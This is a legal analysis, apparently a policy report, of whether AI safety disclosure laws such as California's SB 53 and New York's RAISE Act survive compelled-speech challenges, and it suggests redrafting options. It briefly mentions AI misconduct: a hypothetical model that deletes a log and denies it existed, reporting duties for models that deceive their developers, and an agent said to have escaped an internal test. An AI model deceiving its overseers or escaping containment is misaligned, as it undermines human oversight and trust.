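Colorado's law requires platforms to show minors a notice about how social media affects young people's brains and health once they have used the platform for an hour in a day, or when they use it late at night. Platforms may write the notices themselves as long as they base them on peer-reviewed research or on sources the state has collected. A federal trial judge blocked the law in November 2025, which suggests that a court can block a law that dictates a notice's message even if platforms choose the wording.

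Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit. MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026) quotes the state's argument that the notices contain "factual, research-based information" about the companies' own products. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups told the court that the message is "neither factual nor uncontroversial," according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). Groups like these often favor transparency about technology companies, so their opposition suggests that they object to the prescribed message rather than to disclosure in general.

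Minnesota's law, which requires a warning when users log in, was on hold on July 1, 2026, the day it was due to take effect (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). The hold doesn't seem to reflect a decision on the merits, because in August the state was still opposing an injunction sought by NetChoice, a technology trade group, and arguing that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech" (MediaPost, 2026, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*). NetChoice says scholars intensely debate the mental health effects of social media, the kind of dispute that defeated California's glyphosate warning.

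California's version, AB 56, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It attributes its warning about harm to young people to the US Surgeon General, who did issue such a warning. That makes the law somewhat easier to defend, but the glyphosate warning also cited an outside authority and still failed in court.

The ruling on New York's social media warning law will matter directly to the RAISE Act. NetChoice challenged the law in November 2026, arguing that it makes companies "speak the state's preferred message," according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which might have to decide how settled the science behind a required warning must be.

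Two Fifth Circuit decisions from March 2024 suggest that the court may treat government-written warnings differently depending on whether their claims are disputed. The court blocked Texas from requiring pornography websites to warn that their content is addictive and harms the developing brain, because those claims are disputed. It upheld graphic cigarette warnings, whose claim that smoking causes disease is not seriously disputed.

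### What the winning and losing laws have in common

| Case or law | What the company must publish | Test or main reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Volokh v. James* | Its policy on complaints, in its own terms | Zauderer | Probably valid; back in the Second Circuit |
| *X Corp. v. James* | Its terms of service and moderation reports | Truthful statements about its own service | Upheld by a trial judge |
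| *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* | "18" stickers and signs about ratings | Strict scrutiny | Struck down |
| Texas platform law | Policies, statistics and reasons for removals | Zauderer | Fifth Circuit ruling for the state set aside |
| Florida platform law, general duties | Standards, rule changes and view counts | Zauderer | Eleventh Circuit ruling for the state set aside; not enjoined |
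| Florida platform law, individual duty | Reasons for every removal | Fails Zauderer as too burdensome | Blocked; case sent to trial |
| *Book People v. Wong* | Sexual-content ratings for books | Zauderer rejected | Permanently blocked |
| Colorado warning law | Notices about harm to young users | Dispute over whether the message is factual | Blocked; on appeal |

States have usually won when they required a company to describe a policy or product that it knew better than anyone else, and let it say that it did very little. The laws that lost generally required a company to state a judgment, such as that a book is sexually explicit or that an app damages teenagers' health. Florida's requirement to explain removals is an exception, since it lost only because of the workload it imposed.

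*X Corp. v. James* fits this pattern least well, because New York named the controversial categories and still won. If the Second Circuit agrees with Cronan, a state could safely tell developers which risks to address. If it reverses him, a challenger will argue that the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk is another state-imposed category. New York would then have to distinguish categories of opinion from categories of physical harm. That distinction seems sound, but no appeals court has yet applied it to AI.

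### The federal government's position on compelled AI disclosures

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, on a national policy framework for AI told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws within 90 days. The list had to include laws that may make AI developers disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment. The order's wording leaves open which disclosures would do so.

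The order can't invalidate a state law, and courts owe no deference to Commerce's opinion of what the First Amendment means. Being on the list could still hurt a state, because the order also told Commerce to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws it identified as onerous. Commerce missed its March 2026 deadline.

The order also required the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department formed it in January 2026 and joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in April. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but it left the compelled-speech argument to xAI. It is not known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

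The administration has not opposed AI disclosure requirements in principle. The same order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A federal standard would also compel speech, and if a developer challenged it, the Justice Department would need many of the arguments California is now using to defend its laws.

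## Testing California's SB 53 duty by duty

A developer that sued over SB 53 would have its best chance challenging the duty to publish risk assessments and its worst challenging the duty to disclose basic facts about a model. No court has ruled on any of the duties, so the grades in the table are this report's analysis. "Strong" means California would probably win, "arguable" means either side could win, and "weak" means the state would probably lose. Quotations are from AGORA's copy of the act.

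| Duty | Deciding words | Likely test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | Arguable |
| Follow the framework | "implement, comply with" | Ordinary review of a conduct rule | Strong |
| Publish basic facts about a model and the role of outside evaluators | "release date," "intended uses" | Zauderer or intermediate scrutiny | Strong |
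| Publish the results of completed risk tests | "results of those assessments" | Intermediate scrutiny | Arguable |
| Publish conclusions about the remaining danger | "assessments of catastrophic risks" | Strict scrutiny | Weak |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | "any assessment of catastrophic risk" | Strict scrutiny, or a lenient rule for government reports | Arguable |
| Report an incident that caused harm | "causing death or bodily injury" | Strict scrutiny, or a lenient rule for government reports | Strong |
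| Report a model that deceived its developer | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Strict scrutiny, or a lenient rule for government reports | Arguable |
| Make no false statements about risk | "materially false or misleading" | Depends on whether the statement is commercial | Strong for claims to customers, arguable in public debate |

### Publishing the safety framework

In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies disclose policies they already have. The major developers had frameworks before SB 53 passed, so California can argue that the law mostly requires them to keep publishing existing policies and fill in some gaps.

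That argument doesn't work for a developer without a policy. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," so a page reading "we have no such protocols" would apparently not comply. New York's highest court avoided this problem with the Hateful Conduct Law by reading it to allow roughly that kind of answer, but SB 53's wording leaves a judge little room to do the same. A developer that doesn't believe the risks are real would still have to create protocols for managing them and publish those protocols.

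Most of what the developer would write is still description. To take two invented examples, "Only 12 employees can reach our unreleased model weights" states a fact about security, and "We won't release a model that scores above 60% on our biology test until we have added filters" states a fact about company policy, even if people disagree about whether 60% is the right number. The requirement that is hardest for the state to defend is describing how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release. But a careful developer could explain who does the review and what they look at without declaring that any mitigation is adequate.

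The state will have more trouble showing that the framework is commercial speech. In the climate case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025) argued that a disclosure "about" a transaction has to describe the transaction, including its obligations and terms. A framework doesn't do that, and part of it concerns models that nobody outside the company can use. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Scope 1 and 2 emissions was more favorable to the state, since emissions figures don't describe the terms of a deal either. But the court tied those figures to decisions to invest in the company. California would need a comparable link for frameworks, such as evidence that business customers check a developer's security rules before signing a contract.

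The duty could pass intermediate scrutiny with that evidence, but without it a judge would probably apply strict scrutiny and ask why the developer couldn't file the framework confidentially with the state.

A developer that changes its framework must also publish "a justification for that modification." "Justification" suggests defending the change, not just explaining it, which helps a challenger a little. The state can answer that the company only has to give its real reason, and both *Stolfi* and the Fifth Circuit's share-buyback ruling treated such reasons as facts.

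### Following the framework

The duty to "implement" and "comply with" the framework regulates conduct by requiring a developer to run the tests and keep the safeguards it promised. Courts rarely apply heightened First Amendment scrutiny to conduct rules.

A challenger could object that the state is punishing the company for what it wrote, since a company that promised less could do less without penalty. The Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Two Minnesota newspapers had promised a campaign adviser anonymity but named him as a source, and he lost his job. The Court held that the First Amendment didn't bar his claim over the broken promise, partly because the newspapers had chosen the obligation themselves.

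The comparison is imperfect because California forces large developers to write a framework, whereas nobody forced the newspapers to promise anything. But developers decide how much to promise on each subject, and a developer that skips a promised security test isn't expressing an opinion that the First Amendment would protect.

### Basic facts about the model

The basic facts in the transparency report, such as the release date and supported languages, describe a product and some of its terms of use. All three judges in *Stolfi* accepted requirements to disclose comparable facts about drugs. A model's intended uses are also a matter of fact rather than opinion, because the developer knows what it built the model for.

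A developer that gives its model away could argue that it has no transaction to describe. SB 53 covers free releases because it applies whenever a developer makes a model available for others to use, modify or copy. This argument has some force for a research group that sells nothing, but much less for a company that uses free models to attract paying customers. A smaller developer would also have trouble challenging the law in court, because it would have to show a credible threat of enforcement and SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers.

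The act also requires developers to notify safety staff of their legal rights. The Second Circuit upheld a similar notice requirement for employee handbooks in *CompassCare*, so this duty looks equally secure.

### The challenger's case against published risk assessments

The climate ruling gives a challenger three good arguments against the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments.

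A challenge to SB 53's risk assessments would start with their forecasts. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or enormous damage, so an assessment has to predict future harm. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit objected that SB 261 made companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. An AI developer has to infer the likelihood of a real attack from laboratory tests, and it could cite *Sanchez* to argue that such an inference is not a fact.

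Some of these forecasts also concern the conduct of strangers. Whether a model contributes to a biological attack depends on who gets access to it, what skills and materials they have, and whether they try. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat Scope 3 reports as commercial speech because they described other people's conduct. A developer knows even less about a would-be terrorist than a food company knows about the farmers who supply it. This is probably the challenger's most underrated argument, because a judge can accept it without finding anything political about AI risk.

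The remaining argument is that SB 53 imposes the state's idea of a catastrophe on developers. The law recognizes only certain kinds, so a developer that thinks mass unemployment is the gravest danger from AI must organize its report around California's list instead. The law firm Akerman, writing about the identical definition in Illinois, considers terms such as "expert-level assistance" and "materially contribute" ambiguous. Akerman raises the possibility of a due-process challenge on that ground but doubts it would succeed. A free-speech challenger can still use the ambiguity to argue that a developer must make a judgment before it can say whether a risk falls under the law.

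If these arguments persuade a judge that the summaries aren't commercial speech, California will probably lose. The state would have to explain why it couldn't receive them in confidence, as it already does with summaries of internal risks.

### The state's case and the comparison with climate-risk reports

California's answer is that SB 53 differs from SB 261 in most of the ways that troubled the Ninth Circuit.

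| | SB 261 climate-risk report | SB 53 risk summary | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How climate change threatens the company | How the company's own model could harm others | State |
| Method | An outside reporting standard written into the law | The developer's own framework | State |
| Main material | Forecasts about weather, laws, lawsuits and reputation | Completed tests, with forecasts about misuse | State, for the tests |
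| Who defines the risk | The legislature | The legislature | Challenger |
| Link to a transaction | Investors' decisions | Customers' decisions, but mainly public safety | Challenger |
| Position on policy | How the company should adapt its business | None required | State |

The difference in subject is important because a developer is describing something it made. A model's answers to a set of biology questions are facts about the product, whether or not anyone misuses it. California can therefore require the test results even if it concedes that terrorists' behavior is uncertain. Scope 3 reports had no comparable facts that the company could measure for itself.

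The complaint about a state-imposed framework is also weaker against SB 53, because the developer uses its own method. SB 261 pointed companies to a standard written by someone else and made them explain any gaps. SB 53 requires a summary of assessments "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework," so any speculation in them is the developer's choice.

The definition of catastrophe is less of a problem for the state than it first appears, because the 50-casualty threshold limits what a company has to report, much as Oregon's 10% threshold limits which price increases a drug company has to explain. The company doesn't have to agree that smaller or different harms are unimportant, and it can discuss unemployment as much as it likes in the same document.

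California shouldn't rely too heavily on the argument that SB 53 doesn't require companies to take a policy position, though. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that SB 261 didn't make companies give opinions on climate change. A judge who considers AI risk as contested as climate policy could easily reach the same conclusion about SB 53. The better response is that a judgment can be uncertain without being ideological. An engineer who estimates the chance that a bridge will fail has to use judgment, but isn't taking a political side.

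SB 53 left out testing disclosure requirements that were in SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This lightened the burden on developers but may have made the law harder to defend. Test results are the most factual part of a risk assessment, and SB 53 requires summaries in which a developer may mix them with its conclusions.

### Fact and judgment in a real risk report

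Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it can be to separate the two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of the section on automated research and development (the use of AI to speed up AI research) that its own work had sped up considerably thanks to AI, though by less than a factor of two.

That sentence gives an estimate, though it reads like a measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read a private version of the report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would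 have been more informative than "less than two."

The report's conclusion about danger depends even more on judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An informed outsider could interpret the result differently from Anthropic, even though the company had chosen the threshold and held the data.

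More data doesn't necessarily settle such a dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was accelerating the company's research, reports that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations." Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about the amount of acceleration.

A challenger would cite these reviews to show that a risk assessment isn't "purely factual." The challenger would argue that if experts with privileged access can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, a law that makes a company publish its answer compels it to publish an opinion. The challenger could add that the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a document that isn't "compliant," which gives a state official some influence over how a company describes a borderline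 case.

California can reasonably reply that the choice between describing 1.97 as "less than two" and "about two" is a question of clear writing, not ideology. Accountants have similar disagreements over the value of a company's assets, yet financial statements still contain many facts. California's reply is weaker on the early-warning threshold, because METR and Anthropic disagreed about what the evidence meant.

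The episode also gives California only limited evidence that publication works. METR, an outsider, caught a discrepancy that mattered, but it needed the private version to do so. METR says that for the October study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Readers with only the public documents could not have repeated METR's work.

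Statements about outside reviewers are much easier for the state to defend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, covers a different part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed that they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, that the company could have vetoed publication, and that it redacted nothing. All three statements are plain facts that help readers judge how much weight the review deserves. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved," and an honest summary could look much like these disclosures.

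SB 53 might not cover the research speed-up, because faster research isn't one of the incidents in its definition of catastrophic risk. But a report on cyberattacks or biological weapons would contain the same mixture of measurements, estimates and conclusions. A judge who separated them could let California require developers to disclose their completed tests and results, but not to state a conclusion about how much danger remains. The act doesn't expressly require such a conclusion, so the state's safest argument in court is that a developer can comply without giving one.

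### Reports to the state

Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services reports on models they use only internally and reports of accidents. Neither kind is easily classed as commercial speech, because a model used only internally isn't on sale and an accident report has little to do with anyone's purchase.

The main obstacle to defending the summaries of internal risk is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice*, which applied strict scrutiny to assessments that businesses gave the state in confidence. The passage in *Stolfi* favors a lenient rule for government reports, but it isn't binding. Even if a judge follows *NetChoice*, California has a much better chance of defending these summaries than of defending a public document. A challenger to the public summaries will argue that the state could collect the same information confidentially, and it would be awkward for that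 challenger to then argue that confidential collection is also too great a burden.

SB 53 keeps these summaries out of public records, and the clause that lets the state pass incident reports on to the legislature and the federal government doesn't mention them. The developer has to summarize only the assessments it actually made. But the summaries may still include forecasts and judgments, and a challenger could argue that inspectors could examine the company's test records instead, so the duty stays in the arguable category.

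The requirement to report incidents that caused death or injury should survive even strict scrutiny. The state has a compelling reason to learn about a lethal accident quickly, and often only the developer knows that its model was involved. Under a voluntary system, the companies with the most to hide would not report. The act also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, which would spare developers from reporting twice if such a rule is adopted.

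The developer must give the "reasons the incident qualifies," so it has to apply a legal definition to its own accident. For a death caused by loss of control, this mostly means describing what happened.

The duty to report a deceptive model is harder to defend because it can apply when nobody has been hurt. The developer has to decide that the model used "deceptive techniques" to subvert its controls in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Suppose a model deletes a log file and then outputs a statement that the file never existed. Engineers might disagree about whether this was deception or the result of a badly written instruction. To file the report, the company has to accept the more alarming explanation and estimate how much it raises the risk of a disaster. California can answer that the report is confidential, short and open to later amendment, and that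 a company with doubts can state them.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements restricts speech instead of compelling it, so the compelled-speech tests don't apply. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. If a developer tells customers that its model passed a safety test that was never run, California can punish the developer.

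However, the ban covers any materially false or misleading statement by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models, not just statements to customers. That could include an executive's newspaper essay or testimony against a new bill. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and most justices agreed that a false statement doesn't lose all protection just because it is false. A state that fines people for "misleading" contributions to a political debate would face a difficult case.

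The exemption for good-faith statements helps, but it covers only statements that were also "reasonable under the circumstances." A developer that sincerely but unreasonably believed its model was harmless could still be fined. Public officials who sue for defamation must prove much more, namely that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A court could reduce the problem by reading the ban to cover only statements of fact, but the act requires judges to construe it "liberally," which weighs against a narrow reading.

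The ban applies evenly to both sides of the debate over AI risk. A company could violate it by exaggerating the danger of its model to attract attention or by hiding that danger. This makes it hard to argue that California is favoring one viewpoint.

Anthropic's statement about a factor of two would probably qualify for the exemption even if the ban applied to it, because the statement matched the company's central estimate.

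### How *Moody* limits an attack on the whole law

A facial challenge to all of SB 53 would almost certainly fail under *Moody v. NetChoice*. In that case, the Supreme Court sent challenges to a Texas law and a Florida law back to the lower courts because those courts had concentrated on the main feeds of services such as Facebook and YouTube. The laws might also reach email filters, customer reviews on a marketplace and payment apps, where the free-speech problem could be smaller or absent.

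A court now has to identify everything a law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the rest. Even if every requirement to publish a risk summary under SB 53 were unconstitutional, a judge would have trouble finding that those requirements substantially outweighed the duties to disclose basic facts, report fatal accidents and carry out promised tests.

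The result is less certain when a developer challenges only the duty to publish risk summaries. Akerman estimates that the thresholds in Illinois's law, which match SB 53's, cover perhaps a dozen companies. Suppose those companies publish 40 transparency reports in a year, and the summaries in 30 of them contain only test descriptions and results, while those in the other 10 contain opinions the law required. California should then win under *Moody*, and the companies that published those 10 would have to bring challenges limited to their own reports.

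The Ninth Circuit hasn't always weighed a law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, as *Moody* requires. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided six weeks after *Moody*, it allowed a facial challenge to the children's risk assessments because every covered business had the same duty to give an opinion. It sent other parts of the law back for the *Moody* analysis. The climate plaintiffs had also brought facial challenges, according to a summary of the trial court's ruling by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The appeals court later found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional, although some of the required content was factual.

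A challenger to SB 53 would therefore argue that every large developer has the same duty to assess and describe a catastrophe. California would answer that the duty varies from company to company, because each developer writes its own framework. That answer is stronger than any the state could have given for the children's code, but a judge would have to do more than compare the statutes to evaluate it.

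A developer can avoid most of this dispute by challenging the law only as applied to its own documents. It could show the judge which paragraphs it would leave out if SB 53 didn't exist. But California could reply that the law doesn't require those paragraphs, and a victory might protect only that developer.

### What would remain if a court struck down one duty

SB 53's severability clause preserves whatever a court can enforce without "the invalid provision or application." Because the clause covers applications as well as provisions, a judge could bar the state from demanding opinions about remaining danger while still letting it demand test results.

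The duties depend on one another, however, so a loss in one place can weaken another.

| If a court blocks | These duties still work | This is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The published risk summaries | Basic facts, the framework and all reports to the state | The required public account of test results |
| Only the publication of the framework | The duties to write and follow it | Public checking of the company's promises |
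| The entire framework duty | Basic facts, incident reports and the ban on false statements about risk | The main source of the risk summaries, and any penalty for breaking a promise |

If a court blocked only the publication requirement, developers would still have to write and follow a framework. That duty would be harder to enforce, though, because SB 53 doesn't require them to send the state a copy. The attorney general would have to demand the framework in an investigation or learn about a violation from an employee.

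Losing the whole framework duty would do more damage. The published summaries cover assessments made under the framework, so without one a developer would have nothing it had to summarize for the public. The duty to send internal-risk summaries would remain, but it covers only assessments the developer has made, and the framework is what commits the developer to making them.

California courts also ask whether the legislature would have wanted the remaining parts on their own. The findings describe incident reporting and whistleblower protection as valuable in themselves, which should help those provisions survive. California is now in a weaker position with SB 253, where losing the Scope 3 requirement could still invalidate the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit approved.

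### What lawyers have published about these laws

Lawyers' published opinions somewhat favor the states, but the main ones appeared before the climate ruling. Akerman's analysis of Illinois's SB 315 describes the required disclosures as "descriptions of internal processes and external events, not ideological positions." It concludes that a court could uphold them under Zauderer, though it doesn't rule out a successful challenge. Because SB 315 copies most of SB 53, the reasoning applies to California too. Akerman relies too heavily on its claim that nobody seems to dispute the importance of a policy on catastrophic risk. Some people do dispute it, and in *Sanchez* agreement that a problem is serious wasn't enough to uphold the risk-report requirement.

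Sokhansanj and Arnold are more cautious. They write that AI transparency laws are "not doomed" but become harder to defend when they require interpretive judgments. By that reasoning, SB 53's requirements to disclose basic facts are easier to defend than any requirement to state a conclusion about remaining danger.

Supporters of transparency laws have also worried that xAI could win its case broadly. Chris MacKenzie, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that an xAI victory was improbable but would have enormous consequences. According to Akerman, the technology trade group TechNet objected that Illinois's audit requirement would make private parties reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety. TechNet was opposing the requirement as policy, but its lawyers could repeat the phrase in a First Amendment brief.

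### How New York's and Illinois's versions would fare

New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties, so the main difference is the court. The Second Circuit applies *Zauderer* to disclosures that serve purposes beyond preventing deception, so the duty to disclose basic facts is very secure there, and the duty to disclose test results has a better chance of surviving than in California. The duty to publish a framework is still arguable, because a developer would compare the state's definition of catastrophic risk to the definition of hateful conduct in *Volokh*. The duty to disclose conclusions about remaining danger is slightly more secure than in California because *Sanchez* doesn't bind the Second Circuit, but it is still the weakest part of the law.

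New York's 72-hour deadline makes the duty to report incidents slightly harder to defend. Three days is enough time to report a death but may not be enough to decide whether a model deceived its developer or merely malfunctioned, so the company would have to commit to an explanation sooner than in California.

Illinois's audit duty rates as arguable because the auditor's report mixes factual findings with opinions about the company's internal controls. Even if the Seventh Circuit blocked publication, the audit would keep much of its value because, according to Akerman, developers must also send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

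The audits could also strengthen Illinois's defense of its other disclosure requirements. SB 315 gives auditors access to unredacted documents, the kind of access METR needed to spot the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report. Illinois can therefore argue more convincingly than California that someone will check what developers publish. But the auditor's main job is to check whether the company followed its framework, and a company can do that and still underestimate the danger.

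## Redesigning a disclosure duty to lower the risk

Drafting changes can substantially lower the First Amendment risk of a law that requires AI developers to disclose what they know about dangerous models, but nearly all of them give readers less information. In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask for facts and to connect disclosures to AI products. The climate ruling five months later gave legislators reasons to collect evidence early and to keep the duties in a bill separate.

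### Six drafting choices

Requiring facts instead of judgments probably does the most to protect a disclosure law. A bill can require scores, dates and the number of employees who can access a model's weights, and leave out words such as "adequate" and "acceptable." Readers then lose the developer's interpretation of the results, even though the people who ran a test often understand it best. A 30% score on a hacking test could be alarming or trivial depending on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. The bill can invite developers to add their conclusions, though companies with reassuring conclusions will accept more often.

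Tying the duty to a product on sale strengthens the argument that the required statement is commercial speech. The duty could begin when a developer offers a model to customers, and cover what a business would want to know before connecting that model to its own systems. It would then not cover models that a company uses only internally, including those in the kind of internal test from which OpenAI's agent escaped in 2026. A legislature that wants to know about those models will probably have to ask for that information confidentially.

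If the law lets developers use their own categories, their claim that the state is dictating their speech is much weaker. But readers then can't easily compare companies, and a developer can define its categories to leave out an awkward result. The state can partly fix these problems by having an agency publish its own comparison of the disclosures, which doesn't compel anyone to speak.

Legislators should also record the evidence for each duty before they vote, since California's claims in the climate case fared better where it had studies to support them. A legislature that follows this advice strictly will leave out subjects it can't yet support, which are likely to be the newest dangers. To cover those, it could have developers report to the state in confidence for a trial period, then require them to publish whatever proved useful.

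A right to redact addresses most complaints about trade secrets and security, but it also lets a company remove the details outsiders would need to check its work. A bill could reduce this problem by letting developers redact test questions and methods, but not the fact that a test took place or whether the model exceeded the company's own limit. A developer could still object that even the result alone would help an attacker, so the bill would need an exception for such cases.

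A bill needs more than a standard clause at the end to make its duties severable. WilmerHale calls severability the most consequential open question in the climate case. California courts ask, among other things, whether a judge can remove the invalid words without damaging the rest of the text. Each duty should therefore have its own sentence, deadline and stated purpose, and none should depend on a document that another duty creates. SB 53's risk summaries do not meet this standard because they depend on the framework. With separate duties, however, readers may get a test score without the policy that explains what the company planned to do about it.

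### Rewriting one risky clause

Suppose a bill contains this sentence: "A large developer shall assess the catastrophic risk of the model and publish the assessment." It requires a forecast, uses the state's label for the danger and has no connection to a sale. A safer version might read:

> When a large developer offers a frontier model to customers, it shall publish:
>
> (a) each test it ran to find out whether the model could help cause deaths, serious injuries or major damage, or a statement that it ran no such test;
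>
> (b) for each test, the date, who ran it, the number of attempts, the result, and any limit the developer had set in advance; and
>
> (c) each technical safeguard against such harm in place on the release date, and the result of the developer's latest check of it.
>
> The developer may add any explanation. This section does not require an opinion on how likely or how severe any harm is.

A hypothetical company might comply by writing: "From March 12 to 16, our staff ran the model against 30 practice networks, and it broke into 9. Our limit, set in January, was 15. On release, a filter blocks requests for attack code. In April, it blocked 188 of 200 such requests."

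Readers learn that 6% of the requests got past the filter, but not whether the company considers that dangerous, whether the practice networks resemble real ones, or what the model might do in untested situations. Under the original clause, the company would have had to address at least some of these questions, though perhaps only with vague assurances.

Part (a) depends on the developer's purpose in running the test. A company that thinks AI catastrophes are imaginary can truthfully say that it looked for a danger and found none. But a company could leave its hacking test off the list by calling it a general measure of programming skill. The legislature could close that gap by naming subjects such as biology and hacking, but that would bring back some state-made categories.

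The new clause also gives developers a reason to run fewer tests, because they must publish something about each one. Requiring a company to disclose that it ran no tests discourages it from skipping them entirely, but it could still run one easy test and list it. Only a duty to test would prevent that, and such a duty would regulate conduct rather than speech.

California would likely lose a challenge to the original duty, but the rewrite would probably give it a plausible case. The required content would be more like the reports on companies' own emissions than the climate-risk reports. California would still need evidence that customers use such results, and a judge might think readers would take the list as a whole to mean that the model is dangerous.

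### Reports that only a regulator sees

A confidential report avoids much of what makes compelled speech objectionable. The company doesn't have to address its customers or face a public backlash, and people are unlikely to mistake the report for a message the company chose to send.

People routinely give the government information for its own use. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer had left clients' names off the tax forms that report large cash payments. The Eighth Circuit rejected his compelled-speech argument because the IRS wanted the information for itself and wasn't making him spread a message he disagreed with.

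Securities law requires both public and confidential filings. Public companies discuss their business risks in published annual reports, and advisers to large hedge funds file a confidential form that helps regulators watch for threats to the financial system. The Supreme Court has cited the exchange of information about securities as an example of communication the government can regulate without violating the First Amendment. But these filings concern investments or the people who manage them, so they are only a partial precedent for reports about public safety.

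A subpoena can burden speech even less, because it usually demands documents that already exist, so the company doesn't have to write anything new. A legislature could let its safety office demand a developer's test records instead of a written summary, but the office would need staff who can understand thousands of pages of logs.

The obvious loss is public checking. An outside researcher can't notice a broken promise in a document that only a few officials have read. Having the agency publish the reports would restore this check but would also give up much of the legal advantage, as California found in *X Corp.*

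### Why confidentiality is not a complete defense

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against California in a case about confidential filings. The state required charities that raised money there to file a federal tax schedule naming their major donors, generally those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. It said it needed the names to investigate fraud. Two conservative charities refused because their supporters had faced threats and harassment.

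The Court ruled for the charities 6–3 and held the requirement invalid on its face. It applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure rule to be narrowly tailored to an important interest, but not to be the least restrictive means of serving it. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, yet the trial judge hadn't found "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting the schedules in advance had helped an investigation. The state could have used a subpoena or an audit letter once it suspected a particular charity, but it hadn't seriously considered doing so. One official testified, "I see no reason to change what we've been doing."

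The Court held that confidentiality reduced the burden on donors but didn't remove it, and it found California's promises of confidentiality unreliable. The state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential schedules on its website. An expert witness found that changing one digit in a web address opened hundreds of thousands of confidential documents.

The case was about freedom of association. Donors may stop giving if the government learns their names, but a biology test score doesn't expose anyone's political loyalties. Justice Sonia Sotomayor still warned in dissent that the decision put a "bull's-eye" on reporting requirements in general. Only three justices in the majority endorsed exacting scrutiny for all compelled disclosure of associations. Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch left the choice open.

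A state that collects confidential AI safety reports should be able to show that officials use them, that it considered the alternative of requesting them only after a problem arose, and that it can keep them secure. It has a better reason to collect reports in advance than the charity regulators had, because California received complaints about charities every month, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can complain about a model they have never seen. It would also collect reports from perhaps a dozen developers. The state should avoid asking for more than it needs, particularly about a developer's contacts with advocacy groups, because that would bring the law much closer to the donor case.

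Subpoenas can raise First Amendment problems too. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion, for its donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and workplaces. The lower courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no court had yet ordered the group to comply. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the demand had already injured First Choice by discouraging donors, so the group had standing, meaning the right to sue in federal court. The Court didn't decide whether the subpoena violated the First Amendment (King & Spalding, *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026).

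Confidentiality didn't defeat standing in that case either. According to Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*, the Court reasoned that a demand could discourage donors even if only officials saw the names and a judge might later issue a protective order. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) write in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that recipients of a state's demands can now use the ruling as leverage to narrow them.

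An AI developer would still have to show that a demand chills something the First Amendment protects. First Choice had declarations that the subpoena made donors less likely to give. A company would struggle to produce similar evidence against a demand for server logs, but it would have a stronger claim if officials demanded its correspondence with journalists or its drafts of public statements about regulation. A legislature can reduce the risk by allowing its safety office to demand only technical records and requiring the office to state why it needs them.

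### The FTC's demands to AI companies

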